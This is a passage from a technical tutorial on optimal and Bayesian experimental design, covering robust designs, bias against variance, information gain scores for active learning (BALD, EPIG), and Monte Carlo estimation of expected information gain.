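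This result also shows that a prior that looks neutral can mislead. A uniform prior on the rate assigns a probability of 5/9 to rates above 5 and only 1/9 to rates below 2. A prior that instead gives every doubling of the rate the same probability leads to a best time of 0.26.

| Plan for a rate between 1 and 10 | Times | Efficiency if θ = 1 | θ = 3 | θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local design for a guess of 3 | 0.33 | 42% | 100% | 10% |
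| Average, uniform prior on the rate | 0.18 | 17% | 74% | 64% |
| Average, every doubling equally likely | 0.26 | 29% | 94% | 29% |
| Highest guaranteed efficiency | 0.14 and 0.77 | 48% | 49% | 48% |

Burghaus and Dette cite work by Björn Bornkamp showing that uniform priors give unreasonable designs for several models. Bornkamp's alternative spreads the probability evenly over the curves the model can produce rather than over the parameter values. Burghaus and Dette also study priors that depend on the design, but for these the criterion is generally not concave, so passing the equivalence test no longer proves that a design is optimal.

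The worst-case approach doesn't need a prior, but Atkinson and Woods point out that its designs are often close to a mixture of the local designs for the edges of the range. If the edge values are very unlikely, the experimenter loses precision at the plausible values for little benefit. Worst-case designs are also harder to compute and can include many settings with tiny weights. Both worst-case and prior-based designs tend to use more settings as the uncertainty grows, and Pronzato notes that the limit of p(p + 1)/2 + 1 settings no longer applies.

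Cluster design takes less computation. The experimenter draws many parameter values from the prior, finds the local design for each, groups all the resulting settings into clusters, and measures equally often at the centre of each cluster. This works well when a formula gives the local designs, as it does for the one-variable logistic model.

### Estimating first and designing afterwards

If results arrive quickly enough, the experimenter can use part of the budget for a pilot, estimate the parameters, and use the locally optimal design for those estimates in the second stage. *Identifying locally optimal designs for nonlinear models* (2012) gives this as a reason to study locally optimal designs even when nobody has a good initial guess of the parameters.

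Suppose the true decay rate is 3, the guess is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are 100 readings. Taking all of them at time 1 gives an efficiency of 16%. Taking only 30 at time 1 estimates the rate with a standard error of about 12%, which is accurate enough to place the other 70 close to the best time. The overall efficiency is then about 74%.

This depends on the pilot being informative. If the noise is five times larger, the average of the 30 readings has an expected value of about 0.05 and a standard error of 0.09, so it can easily be negative, and then no rate fits it. Spreading the pilot over a range of times, as the worst-case plan does, protects against this.

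A pilot experiment also uses up measurements that could have gone to the best settings. In Zabolotnii's study of errors whose shape varies with the dose, designs based on a pilot that used a third of the measurements raised A-efficiency by only 1.4% to 2.0%, against 4.7% when the shapes were known. The experimenter can also update the estimate after every few measurements, but in an agricultural trial each update may take a season.

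### A straight line that is really a curve

So far we have assumed that the form of the model is right and only its parameters are unknown. Taking half the measurements at each end of the range gives the best estimate of a line's slope, but it can't reveal curvature. If the true relationship includes a term βx², the fitted line is too high by β in the middle, however many measurements we take.

Moving a third of the measurements to the centre raises the variance of the slope by 50%, and makes the curvature visible as a gap between the average at the centre and the average at the two ends. A standard test for lack of fit compares this gap with the noise:

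1. Fit the line by least squares.
2. Estimate σ² from the differences between repeated measurements at the same setting. This estimate, called pure error, doesn't depend on the model.
3. Compare the distances between the group averages and the line with what pure error alone would produce. An F-test does this.

A lack-of-fit test needs repeated measurements and more distinct settings than parameters. D-optimal designs for polynomials never meet the second requirement, because they use exactly as many settings as there are parameters.

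With 60 measurements, 20 at each of −1, 0 and 1, the standard error of the curvature is 0.27σ, and a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a curvature of 0.77σ. Putting fewer measurements at the centre gives a more precise slope but a less sensitive test for curvature. With 27, 6 and 27 measurements, the slope's variance is only 11% higher than with all 60 split evenly between −1 and 1, but the curvature must be about 1.2σ to have the same chance of detection.

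Some departures from the assumed model still can't be detected with the three settings. At −1, 0 and 1, x³ equals x, so a cubic term can't be distinguished from extra slope. The experimenter needs at least four settings to detect one.

### Box and Draper on variance and bias

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, assumed that the fitted model is always somewhat wrong. They wanted the fitted polynomial to be close to the true curve over a region of interest, so they averaged the squared prediction error over that region and split it into variance, which comes from noise, and bias, which comes from the polynomial's inability to follow the curve.

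For a line fitted to a parabola between −1 and 1, with the settings placed symmetrically, the split depends on the settings only through c, the average of x². In units of σ²/n, the variance and bias are

V = 1 + 1/(3c)

B = k²[(c − 1/3)² + 4/45], where k = β√n/σ.

V falls as the settings spread out, but B is smallest at c = 1/3, which is the value of c when the settings are spread evenly over the interval. The term 4/45 is the misfit of the best possible line, so no design can remove it.

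The table compares four plans at k² = 20, close to the curvature at which Box and Draper's best design has equal variance and bias. The spread is √c, the root mean square distance of the settings from the centre.

| Plan | Spread | Variance | Bias that depends on the design | Unavoidable misfit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 1 | 1.33 | 8.89 | 1.78 | 12.00 |
| A third at each of −1, 0, 1 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 2.22 | 1.78 | 5.50 |
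| Box and Draper's best spread | 0.62 | 1.87 | 0.05 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| Evenly spread | 0.58 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.78 | 3.78 |

Minimising bias alone gives a spread of 0.58, and minimising the sum of bias and variance gives 0.62, so ignoring variance hardly changes the design. Minimising variance alone pushes the settings as far apart as possible. Even when variance contributes four times as much as bias, Box and Draper's best spread is only 0.72. They concluded that if designers had to ignore either bias or variance, it might be better to ignore variance.

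They admitted that the "typical" case of equal contributions was not a precise idea. They argued that experimenters choose a region and a polynomial for which the misfit is no larger than the noise. But k grows with √n, so curvature that is harmless in a small experiment can dominate the error in a large one.

Curvature too small for a test to find reliably can still make the two-ended plan worse than an even spread. Putting half the measurements at each end gives a lower total than an even spread only if β is below 1.2σ/√n, but the standard error of β is 2.1σ/√n even with a third of the measurements at the centre. At k² = 20, the test misses the curvature more than 40% of the time. A test that finds no lack of fit is therefore weak evidence that the two-ended plan would have been safe.

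All symmetric plans with the same spread have the same total error, so Box and Draper chose among them to make lack of fit easy to detect. Taking half the measurements at −0.62 and half at 0.62 can't reveal curvature, but taking 19% at each end and 62% in the centre gives the same spread and reveals it clearly.

Azriel (2021), in *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators*, argues that bias dominates here because the analysis uses ordinary least squares. When the true relationship is curved, ordinary least squares finds the line that fits best at the measured settings, and more data doesn't bring it closer to the line that fits best over the whole region. Azriel instead draws the settings at random from a density and weights each measurement by the inverse of the density at its setting. The resulting estimate approaches the best line for the region, and its bias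 becomes negligible compared with its variance as the number of measurements grows.

When the noise variance is no larger than the allowed mean squared misfit, Azriel's best density for fitting a line is proportional to 1 + 3x², so it is four times as high at the ends as in the middle. Compared with drawing settings uniformly, this density halves the misfit part of Azriel's worst-case error and leaves the noise part unchanged. In simulations where the true curve was quadratic or cubic, the random designs generally did better than fixed ones. The result holds for large samples, but in small ones the random draw can place the settings badly.

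### Designs that protect against misfit

Box and Draper assumed that they knew which terms the model left out. In 1975 Peter Huber dropped this assumption for the straight line and looked for the design with the smallest worst-case error over a large class of possible departures from it. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, describes the general form of this approach, which minimises

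(1 − ν) × variance + ν × largest bias,

where both terms are averages over the region and the bias is squared. *Jittering and Clustering* (2023) describes ν as the importance that the experimenter gives to errors from bias relative to errors from variance. At ν = 0 the solution is the I-optimal design, and at ν = 1 it is an even spread.

Wiens's example is a straight-line model with 40 equally spaced candidate settings. Placing half the measurements at each end gives a variance of 54 on Wiens's scale, compared with 80 for spreading them evenly, but makes the largest squared bias 20 times as great. Wiens proves that the designs between these extremes also solve two problems that are simpler to state: minimising variance with a limit on the largest bias, and minimising the largest bias with a limit on variance. An experimenter can therefore set a tolerable bias without having to interpret ν.

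The theory limits the departure from the assumed model to a multiple of 1/√n, so that bias and variance stay comparable as n grows. If the misfit does not shrink with n, the experimenter should give bias more weight in a large experiment.

Wiens found that the Adams rounding method described earlier is often unstable for these designs and can greatly increase the error, for example when fitting a parabola with 14 measurements. Wiens instead rounds every count up, then removes measurements one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal increases the error least.

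If the experimenter can name the terms that might be missing from the model, a design can protect against them. The R package in *MOODE* (2024) combines criteria for precise parameter estimates, power to detect the missing terms, and the bias those terms would cause if left out. It can also account for how well repeated measurements estimate the noise. The bias calculation needs a size for each missing coefficient, which the package sets to one prior standard deviation from the prior mean. If these coefficients are set to zero, the bias criterion measures only variance.

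### The objection that designs are optimal only for the assumed model

Practitioners have long complained that the alphabetic criteria rely on assumptions that real experiments don't meet. *Practical Aspects for Designing Statistically Optimal Experiments*, by authors at a company that sells design software, repeats the objection that "no postulated model can ever be assumed to be fully correct". It points out that neither the D-optimal nor the I-optimal design in its example allows a test for lack of fit. Slides from a 2012 US defence industry conference (NDIA) quote Huber's comparison with a souped-up car, in which optimising speed alone produces "a delicate gas-guzzler".

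A design computed for the smallest plausible model may be unable to fit a larger one. For example, a plan with half the runs at each end of the range has zero efficiency for a parabola. The usual remedy is to compute the design for a larger model than the experimenter expects to need. A plan with a third of the runs at each end and a third in the middle is D-optimal for a parabola and still has a D-efficiency of 82% for a straight line, a modest loss for being able to fit either. This approach requires many more runs when there are many factors, because the number of possible extra terms grows quickly. With ten factors, a linear model has 11 parameters and a full quadratic has 66.

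Every choice of settings, including an even spread, depends on some idea of the curve. Before taking any measurements, the experimenter can at least use optimal design theory to calculate how well each choice would perform under several models. But the calculation covers only the models the experimenter thought to include.

Experimenters who can measure in stages don't have to take all the measurements for the larger model at the start. Box and Draper wanted a first design that could serve as the core of a larger one if the simple model failed. For example, an experimenter who takes 27, 6 and 27 measurements at −1, 0 and 1 and finds curvature can add 21 more at 0. The combined 81 measurements form the D-optimal design for the parabola.

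## Score a measurement by information gain or by variance reduction

An experimenter with a prior can score a plan by the posterior it is likely to produce, instead of by the information matrix at guessed parameter values. Two common scores are the expected drop in entropy and the expected drop in variance. For a single unknown with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, both scores rank plans in the same order. With several unknowns, or a posterior that isn't Gaussian, the rankings can be completely different.

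### Entropy and expected information gain

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If an unknown takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when one value is certain and largest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. For a continuous unknown, an integral replaces the sum.

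Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, was concerned with experiments meant "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". His score, the expected information gain, is

H(θ) − average over y of H(θ | y),

where H(θ | y) is the entropy of the posterior after outcome y. The average uses the probabilities that the prior and the model together give to each outcome, so the experimenter can calculate it before measuring anything.

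The gain also has a second form, with the unknown and the outcome exchanged:

H(y) − average over θ of H(y | θ).

The two forms are equal because, by Bayes' rule, the ratio of posterior to prior, p(θ | y)/p(θ), equals p(y | θ)/p(y). Both forms are the average of the logarithm of this ratio, and this average is called the mutual information between θ and y.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and you toss it once. The prior entropy is 0.693 nats. Tails has probability 1/4 and shows that the coin is fair, which leaves no entropy. Heads leaves a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed, with entropy 0.637. The expected gain is 0.693 − 0.75 × 0.637 = 0.216 nats. In the second form, the outcome has entropy 0.562. The toss has entropy 0.693 if the coin is fair and 0 if it is two-headed, which averages to 0.347, so the expected gain is again 0.562 − 0.347 ≈ 0.216 nats.

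The gain is never negative on average, but a single outcome can increase the entropy. Suppose you are 90% sure that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the only alternative is that it lands tails nine times in ten. A tail makes the two equally likely, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. The tail was still informative as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, which is the posterior average of log(posterior/prior). This divergence is never negative, and here it is 0.51 nats. The two measures can differ for a single outcome, but averaged over the outcomes of this toss they both give 0.15 nats.

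The second form is often easier to use. If the noise has the same distribution at every setting, the average of H(y | θ) is the same for every design, so the best measurement is the one whose outcome is hardest to predict. Statisticians call this rule maximum entropy sampling.

### Why entropy

Many other quantities also fall as knowledge grows. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, gave a reason to choose entropy. He treated the scientist's task as a decision about which probability distribution q to report for θ, with a reward that depends on the report and on the true value. He required two things of the reward:

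- It is proper, which means that the scientist does best by reporting exactly what they believe.
- It is local, which means that it depends on q only through the density that q gives to the true value.

Let p be the scientist's actual belief. They maximise the average reward ∫ p(θ) u(q(θ), θ) dθ while keeping the total probability in q at one. At the maximum, p(θ)u′(q(θ), θ) equals the same constant A for every θ, where u′ is the derivative with respect to the reported density. Properness requires this to hold when q = p, so u′ = A/p(θ). The constant can't depend on the rest of p, because locality makes the left side depend only on the density at θ. Integrating gives

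u = A log q(θ) + B(θ).

The average score of an honest report is therefore −A times its entropy, plus a term from B. That term has the same average before and after the experiment, so the expected improvement in score is A times the expected information gain.

Locality is more debatable than properness. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg, and two reports give 10 mg the same density. One puts the rest of its probability near 11 mg and the other near 100 mg. Both get the same logarithmic reward, although a doctor would much rather have the first. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) shows that many other proper rewards exist if the reward may also depend on derivatives of the density at the true value.

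*On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) sets minimal requirements for a measure of information. An experiment whose outcome is unrelated to θ must score zero. If adding random noise to one experiment's data can imitate the data of another, the first experiment must score at least as high as the second. Expected information gain and several other measures meet these requirements.

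### The formula for Gaussian unknowns

A Gaussian distribution with covariance S has an entropy of ½ log det S plus a constant. With a Gaussian prior and a linear model, the posterior covariance is, as before, (S⁻¹ + F)⁻¹ with F = M/σ². The gain is therefore

½ log det S − ½ log det (S⁻¹ + F)⁻¹ = ½ log det(I + SF).

The prior covariance S does not depend on the design, so maximising the gain is the same as minimising the determinant of the posterior covariance, a criterion called Bayesian D-optimality. As the number of measurements grows, S⁻¹ matters less, and the best design approaches the ordinary D-optimal one.

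The Bayesian version, unlike the ordinary criterion, works with fewer measurements than parameters, because S⁻¹ keeps the matrix invertible. It also extends to an unknown function, such as the temperature across a region. Huan and colleagues explain that the determinant of the posterior covariance then becomes useless, because the covariance's eigenvalues shrink towards zero, but the information gain is still well defined.

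For a single measurement at x, the gain is ½ log(1 + f(x)ᵀSf(x)/σ²), half the increase in log det M that greedy selection maximises.

Information gain does not depend on units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of centimetres adds log 10 to its entropy both before and after the experiment, so the difference stays the same. The gain also stays the same under any other one-to-one change of parameters, such as from θ to log θ, whether or not the distributions are Gaussian.

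### Squared error and variance

Suppose the experimenter will report a single estimate of θ and pay a cost equal to its squared error. The best estimate is then the posterior mean, and the expected cost is the posterior variance. With several unknowns and a matrix B of costs, the expected cost is the average of tr(B Cov(θ | y)) over the outcomes. In the linear-Gaussian model the posterior covariance is the same for every outcome, so the experimenter minimises

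tr(B(S⁻¹ + F)⁻¹).

This is Bayesian A-optimality when B is the identity matrix and a Bayesian form of L-optimality otherwise. *Bayesian Experimental Design* (Chaloner and Verdinelli, 1995) presents both scores as cases of one procedure, in which the experimenter chooses a utility and picks the design with the highest average utility.

The reduction in entropy depends on the ratio by which a variance shrinks, and the reduction in squared error depends on the amount. Suppose a length has a prior variance of 100 mm² and an independent temperature has a prior variance of 1 °C². Experiment A measures the length with a noise variance of 100 mm², and experiment B measures the temperature with a noise variance of 1/9 °C².

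| Experiment | Variance before and after | Information gain (nats) | Variance reduction, length in mm | Variance reduction, length in cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (length) | 100 to 50 | 0.35 | 50 | 0.5 |
| B (temperature) | 1 to 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Information gain ranks B first whatever the units, but variance reduction ranks A first when the length is in millimetres and B first when it is in centimetres.

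As with ordinary A-optimality, the ranking stops depending on the units once the experimenter weights each variance by how much errors in that quantity matter. If an error of one millimetre matters as much as an error of one degree, variance reduction ranks A first in either unit.

The two scores can disagree even when all the units are the same. Suppose you have 40 measurements to divide between two quantities, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 3 for the second, and you know almost nothing about either beforehand. Information gain is largest with 20 measurements of each, whatever the noise. Total variance is smallest when the numbers of measurements are proportional to the standard deviations, which is the rule Peirce found for his pendulum. That means 10 measurements of the first and 30 of the second, for a total variance of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the equal split.

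### A sensor that teaches a lot and leaves the variance alone

A target is somewhere on a 10-metre track, with every position equally likely. A sensor at the midpoint measures the distance to the target, rounded down to a tenth of a metre, but can't detect the direction. Another sensor detects only which side of the midpoint the target is on.

The distance sensor narrows the target's position to two 10 cm stretches, 2% of the track, which gives log 50 = 3.9 nats of information. But the stretches are mirror images about the midpoint, so the midpoint is still the best single estimate, and the average variance stays at its prior value of 8.3 m². The side sensor gives only 0.7 nats and lowers the variance to 2.1 m².

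If you have to stop at one place on the track and want to minimize the expected squared distance to the target, the side sensor is better. If you can search both stretches, or use the other sensor later, the distance sensor is better. Variance reduction is the right score when somebody will act on an estimate and can say how much each error matters. Information gain suits experiments whose results will have uses that nobody can list yet, and experiments with different kinds of parameters and no agreed way to weigh their errors. It also applies when the unknown isn't a number, such as which of several models is true, although Huan and colleagues note that this requires the true model to be among the candidates.

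A measurement can score a high information gain from precision that has no use. Cutting the standard deviation of a part's length from 0.01 mm to 0.001 mm gains 2.3 nats, even if the part only has to fit to the nearest millimetre.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

The variance of a measurement Y has two sources, the noise and the experimenter's ignorance of θ. The law of total variance separates them:

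Var(Y) = average of Var(Y | θ) + Var(E[Y | θ]).

We can prove it by splitting the deviation Y − E[Y] into the noise, Y − E[Y | θ], and E[Y | θ] − E[Y], then squaring and averaging. The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero for every θ.

The average of Var(Y | θ) is irreducible because it would remain even if the experimenter knew θ exactly. The variance of E[Y | θ] is reducible because it shrinks with more data. In the linear model, the variance of the reading at x is the sum of the irreducible noise variance σ² and the reducible prediction variance f(x)ᵀSf(x).

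We can compare a coin known to be fair with one whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

| Coin | Variance of next toss | Irreducible part | Reducible part | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown probability of heads | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.19 |

The next toss is equally unpredictable for both coins, and no yes-or-no outcome can have a higher variance or entropy. But we learn nothing from tossing the fair coin. A rule that chooses the measurement with the most uncertain outcome ranks the two coins equally, so it may keep tossing the fair one forever. After 100 tosses of the other coin, the average reducible part of its variance has fallen to 0.0016, while the irreducible part is still 0.167.

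Noise is irreducible only relative to the model and to what the experimenter can observe. A better instrument lowers σ², and a new explanatory variable can make some of the apparent noise predictable.

Exchanging θ and y in the law shows that the expected reduction in the variance of θ equals the variance of the posterior mean, Var(E[θ | y]). This score depends only on how far the measurement is likely to move the estimate. The distance sensor scores zero because the estimate stays at the midpoint whatever the reading.

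### A lower limit on information from variance

Although the two scores can disagree, a large variance reduction guarantees some information. The link is Pinsker's inequality. For two distributions P and Q, it states that

KL(P, Q) ≥ 2δ²,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats and δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event.

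Suppose Y lies between 0 and 1. The difference between its means under P and Q is the integral of y(p(y) − q(y)). Since y is at most 1, this is no larger than the integral of p − q over the region where p is the larger, which is δ. The same argument works with P and Q exchanged, so the means differ by at most δ, and

KL(P, Q) ≥ 2(E_P[Y] − E_Q[Y])².

Now let P be the distribution of Y for a particular θ, and let Q be its distribution averaged over the prior. The average of KL(P, Q) over θ is the mutual information, and the average of the squared difference in means is the variance of the conditional mean. Therefore

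expected information gain ≥ 2 Var(E[Y | θ]).

If Y has a range of width R instead of 1, the right side is divided by R². For the coin with unknown probability of heads, the lower bound is 2 × 0.083 = 0.167 nats, and the true gain is 0.193 nats.

Only the reducible variance appears in the bound, so a noisy outcome doesn't guarantee any information gain. An experiment can also be informative when the reducible variance is zero, for example when θ affects the spread of the readings but not the mean of Y. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) uses the inequality to replace mutual information with a variance that is easier to calculate, in problems where each choice of measurement also earns a reward.

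### Choosing which data to label

In machine learning, the measurement is often a label. A laboratory may have a million unlabelled images and enough money for experts to classify a few hundred. Choosing which inputs to label is called active learning, and the set of candidates is called the pool.

David MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) derived separate scores for information about the model's parameters, about its predictions in a region of interest, and about the choice between two models. For a linear model with constant noise, the parameter score picks the input with the largest prediction variance, as Wynn's algorithm does. MacKay noted that all three scores assume the correct model is among those under consideration, which he thought might be their main weakness.

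Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996) used variance instead in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*. They split a learner's expected squared error at each input into noise, squared bias and variance. The choice of data doesn't affect the noise, and they assumed that the bias was negligible. For each candidate, their method estimates the learner's variance after adding it and averages this over reference inputs drawn from the distribution where predictions will be needed. It then picks the candidate with the lowest average. This is I-optimality, applied one measurement at a time.

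They tested it on a simulated robot arm with two joints, where the learner had to predict the position of the tip from the joint angles. At each step the program compared 64 random candidates using 64 reference points. With a model made of 60 Gaussian distributions, the mean squared error was consistently a third of that from random selection, averaged over ten runs. A method that fits local straight lines also had significantly lower error than with random data. They warned that ignoring bias can cause large errors when the model fits poorly, a problem Box and Draper had raised. For neural networks, selecting examples this way was approximate and took a lot of computation, because it meant inverting a matrix with a row for every weight and retraining the network after each new example.

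### Disagreement between plausible models

Calculating the gain as a drop in the entropy of the parameters is awkward for large models. With 1,000 candidates and two possible labels, choosing which candidate to label next takes 2,000 new posteriors. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses Lindley's other form of the gain, which needs only the current posterior and the entropy of the label. The method is called Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

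For a yes-or-no label, BALD takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose ten plausible models each give a probability that an image shows a tumour. If all ten give 0.5, the score is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 nats. If five give 0.9 and five give 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, because the label would be evidence for one group of models over the other.

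Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD with a Gaussian process classifier, a model that puts a prior on functions and expects nearby inputs to have similar labels. In one artificial dataset, a block of noisy points lay on the boundary between the two classes. Maximum entropy sampling did badly there because it doesn't distinguish noise in the labels from uncertainty about the function. Query by committee, which picks the point where the votes of sampled models are most evenly split, also did badly because a vote doesn't record how confident each model is. On many real datasets maximum entropy sampling did as well as BALD, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those datasets had little noise.

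They also counted the labels each method needed to reach 97.5% of the performance given by labeling the whole pool. Every rival needed more than BALD on average. The closest needed a median of 1.4 extra labels, but it took much more computation and had access to the test inputs. BALD sometimes did badly on its first few choices, when the model had too little data, and they suggested picking those at random.

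### Information about predictions

Houlsby and colleagues saw it as an advantage that BALD needs no test inputs, since the experimenter may not know them in advance. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) consider this a flaw, because most users of machine learning want good predictions on a particular kind of input, and not everything a model could learn about its parameters helps with that.

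Fitting a straight line shows the difference. Suppose the intercept and slope have independent priors with variance 1, the noise variance is 1, and you only need predictions at x = 0. You can measure at x = 0 or x = 10.

| Measure at | Gain about the line (nats) | Reduction in prediction variance at 0 | Gain about a reading at 0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.144 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

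Measuring at 10 gives far more information about the line, but almost all of it is about the slope, which has no effect at 0. In flexible models, the information gained about the whole function can exceed the information about the values of interest by any amount. Bickford Smith and colleagues give a Gaussian process example in which, as measurements become more numerous and more distant, the information gained about the function grows to infinity while the gain about its values between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

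Their score, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), is the average mutual information between a candidate's label and the label of a target input drawn at random from a distribution the user chooses. In classification, if the model's beliefs are right, maximising EPIG is equivalent to minimising the expected error on the targets, measured as the negative log probability of the correct label. EPIG is therefore the logarithmic counterpart of the score that Cohn and colleagues used for squared error.

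In the first experiment, the learner could request 50 labels for points in a plane. BALD did worse as the pool of candidate points grew, because larger pools contain more remote, atypical points. With 100,000 candidates, it did much worse than random selection. EPIG did not have this problem. EPIG also matched or beat BALD on three standard datasets with two kinds of model.

The largest difference came from a handwritten-digit test where the learner only had to distinguish 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG also beat BALD and random selection when the pool matched the task exactly, and it still performed well when the targets were a sample of the pool. EPIG takes more computation because, for classification, the amount is multiplied by the number of sampled targets. The experiments covered only classification, with fairly small models and at most a few hundred labels.

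Scoring measurements by predictions is older than the name EPIG. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces EPIG to MacKay's mean marginal information gain, and also examines a joint version that considers all the test labels together. Experimenters outside machine learning also have to choose between learning about parameters and improving predictions. In an example from Huan and colleagues, a single sensor measures a substance that spreads from an unknown source and drifts with a current. The best sensor positions for locating the source are very different from the best ones for predicting the later concentration at a given point.

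Labellers usually label records in batches, and a batch chosen by adding up separate scores can be full of near-copies. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) finds that approximating the information gain about the parameters by a trace has this defect, because the traces of the separate records add up. Maximising the trace of M for the parabola had the same problem. The corresponding approximation of EPIG is not a sum of separate scores.

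Researchers are now applying predictive scores to other kinds of models. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) adapts the approach to estimating how the effect of a treatment varies from person to person. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies it to tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables. Given some labelled rows from a new table as input, they can make predictions for other rows without retraining. For each candidate row, the method adds each possible label in turn and measures how the predictions for target rows change. The score is zero exactly when no possible label would change those predictions. The method needs no explicit parameters, so there is no need to decide what information about them is worth.

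Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) write in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that expected information gain is the most common score in Bayesian design and typically performs best. They add that its success depends on how well the model matches reality, and that simple rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

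## Compute information gain and plan several measurements ahead

In a linear model with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the expected information gain has an exact formula. For most other models, the experimenter has to estimate it from simulated experiments, which takes much more computation than estimating an ordinary average. When measurements come one after another, the experimenter can either choose each one for its own gain or plan the whole sequence together.

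### An average inside a logarithm

The gain from a measurement is the average of

log p(y | θ) − log p(y)

over parameter values θ drawn from the prior and the outcomes y that they produce. The model supplies p(y | θ). But p(y), the overall probability of the outcome, is itself an average of p(y | θ) over the whole prior, and usually nobody has a formula for it. The experimenter needs a new value of it for every simulated outcome. Using the posterior form of the gain doesn't help, because Bayes' rule divides by the same p(y). Statisticians call the gain doubly intractable because it needs one difficult average inside another.

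This is a minor problem when there are only a few possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no answer, the experimenter can draw a thousand parameter values, average their probabilities of "yes", and use that average throughout. BALD, the active learning method described earlier, works this way. The problem becomes serious when outcomes are continuous or too numerous to list, such as the joint answers to thirty yes-or-no questions, which have about a billion combinations.

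### Nested Monte Carlo

The standard estimator runs one simulation inside another:

1. Draw θ from the prior and simulate an outcome y from it.
2. Draw M new parameter values from the prior and average the probability of y over them. This average estimates p(y).
3. Record log p(y | θ) minus the logarithm of the average from step 2.
4. Repeat N times and average the recorded values.

The result is too high on average. The estimate of p(y) is unbiased, but the logarithm curves downwards, so an underestimate of p(y) lowers the logarithm by more than an equal overestimate raises it. For large M, the bias is about half the variance of the estimated p(y), divided by p(y)² and averaged over the outcomes. The bias therefore shrinks as 1/M, while the variance of the final average shrinks as 1/N.

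To reach an error of size ε, N has to grow as 1/ε² and M as 1/ε. The computation is proportional to NM, so it grows as 1/ε³. Reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as much computation, compared with a hundred times as much for an ordinary Monte Carlo average.

This bias does harm because it varies between designs. Huan and colleagues give an example with four unknown parameters, only some of them of interest, where the exact gain is known. The bias is largest for the most informative designs, because few draws from the prior land near the values that the outcome leaves plausible. This hides where the true optimum is.

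Importance sampling draws the inner values from a rough approximation to the posterior and reweights them to correct for the approximation. This reduces bias and variance, but the computation required still grows as 1/ε³. A Gaussian approximation can make the estimate unstable if the posterior has heavy tails.

Multilevel Monte Carlo improves the rate to 1/ε². It computes many estimates with few inner draws each, then adds corrections for using two, four or eight times as many. Each correction compares the estimate from one set of inner draws with the average of the estimates from its two halves. Both sides of the comparison use the same draws, so most of the noise cancels, and the corrections with many inner draws need few repetitions. Rainforth and colleagues describe a version by Goda and colleagues that picks the number of inner draws in the correction at random and reweights the result,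 which removes the bias.

### Upper and lower bounds

The experimenter can fit one probability density q(y) to a batch of simulated outcomes instead of estimating p(y) separately for every outcome. The average of log p(y | θ) − log q(y) then exceeds the true information gain by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(y) to q(y). This divergence is never negative, so the average is an upper bound on the gain, and a better fit makes the bound tighter.

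Fitting an approximate posterior q(θ | y) instead, and averaging log q(θ | y) − log p(θ), gives a lower bound by the same argument. This bound also works for simulators that can generate outcomes but can't calculate their probabilities. With either bound, the amounts of computation needed for fitting and averaging add instead of multiplying. In a spectroscopy example shown by Huan and colleagues, the two bounds approached the true gain. A nested Monte Carlo estimate still appeared to be too high with 1.58 million samples, between a hundred and ten thousand times as many as the bounds used.

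Adam Foster and colleagues found a lower bound that needs no fitting. It changes the nested estimator in one respect, by including the value θ₀ that produced the outcome in the inner average. With L other draws from the prior, called contrasts, the bound is the average of

log [p(y | θ₀) / ((1/(L + 1)) Σ p(y | θₗ))],

where the sum runs from l = 0 to L. Because θ₀ tends to explain the outcome better than a random draw does, including it makes the denominator too large on average and the estimated gain too small. The bound becomes exact as L grows.

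The sum in the denominator always contains p(y | θ₀), so the ratio cannot exceed L + 1 and the bound cannot exceed log(L + 1). With L = 1,023 contrasts, the bound is at most 6.9 nats, or 10 bits, however informative the experiment is.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely hypotheses. One experiment identifies the right hypothesis exactly, a gain of 9.2 nats, and another narrows the list to ten, a gain of 6.9 nats. With 1,023 contrasts, the bound gives about 6.9 nats for the exact experiment and 6.3 for the other. It ranks them correctly but shrinks the difference from 2.3 nats to 0.5. Nested Monte Carlo with 1,023 inner draws fails for the exact experiment. 90% of the time, no draw matches the true hypothesis, so the estimate of p(y) is zero and the estimated gain is infinite.

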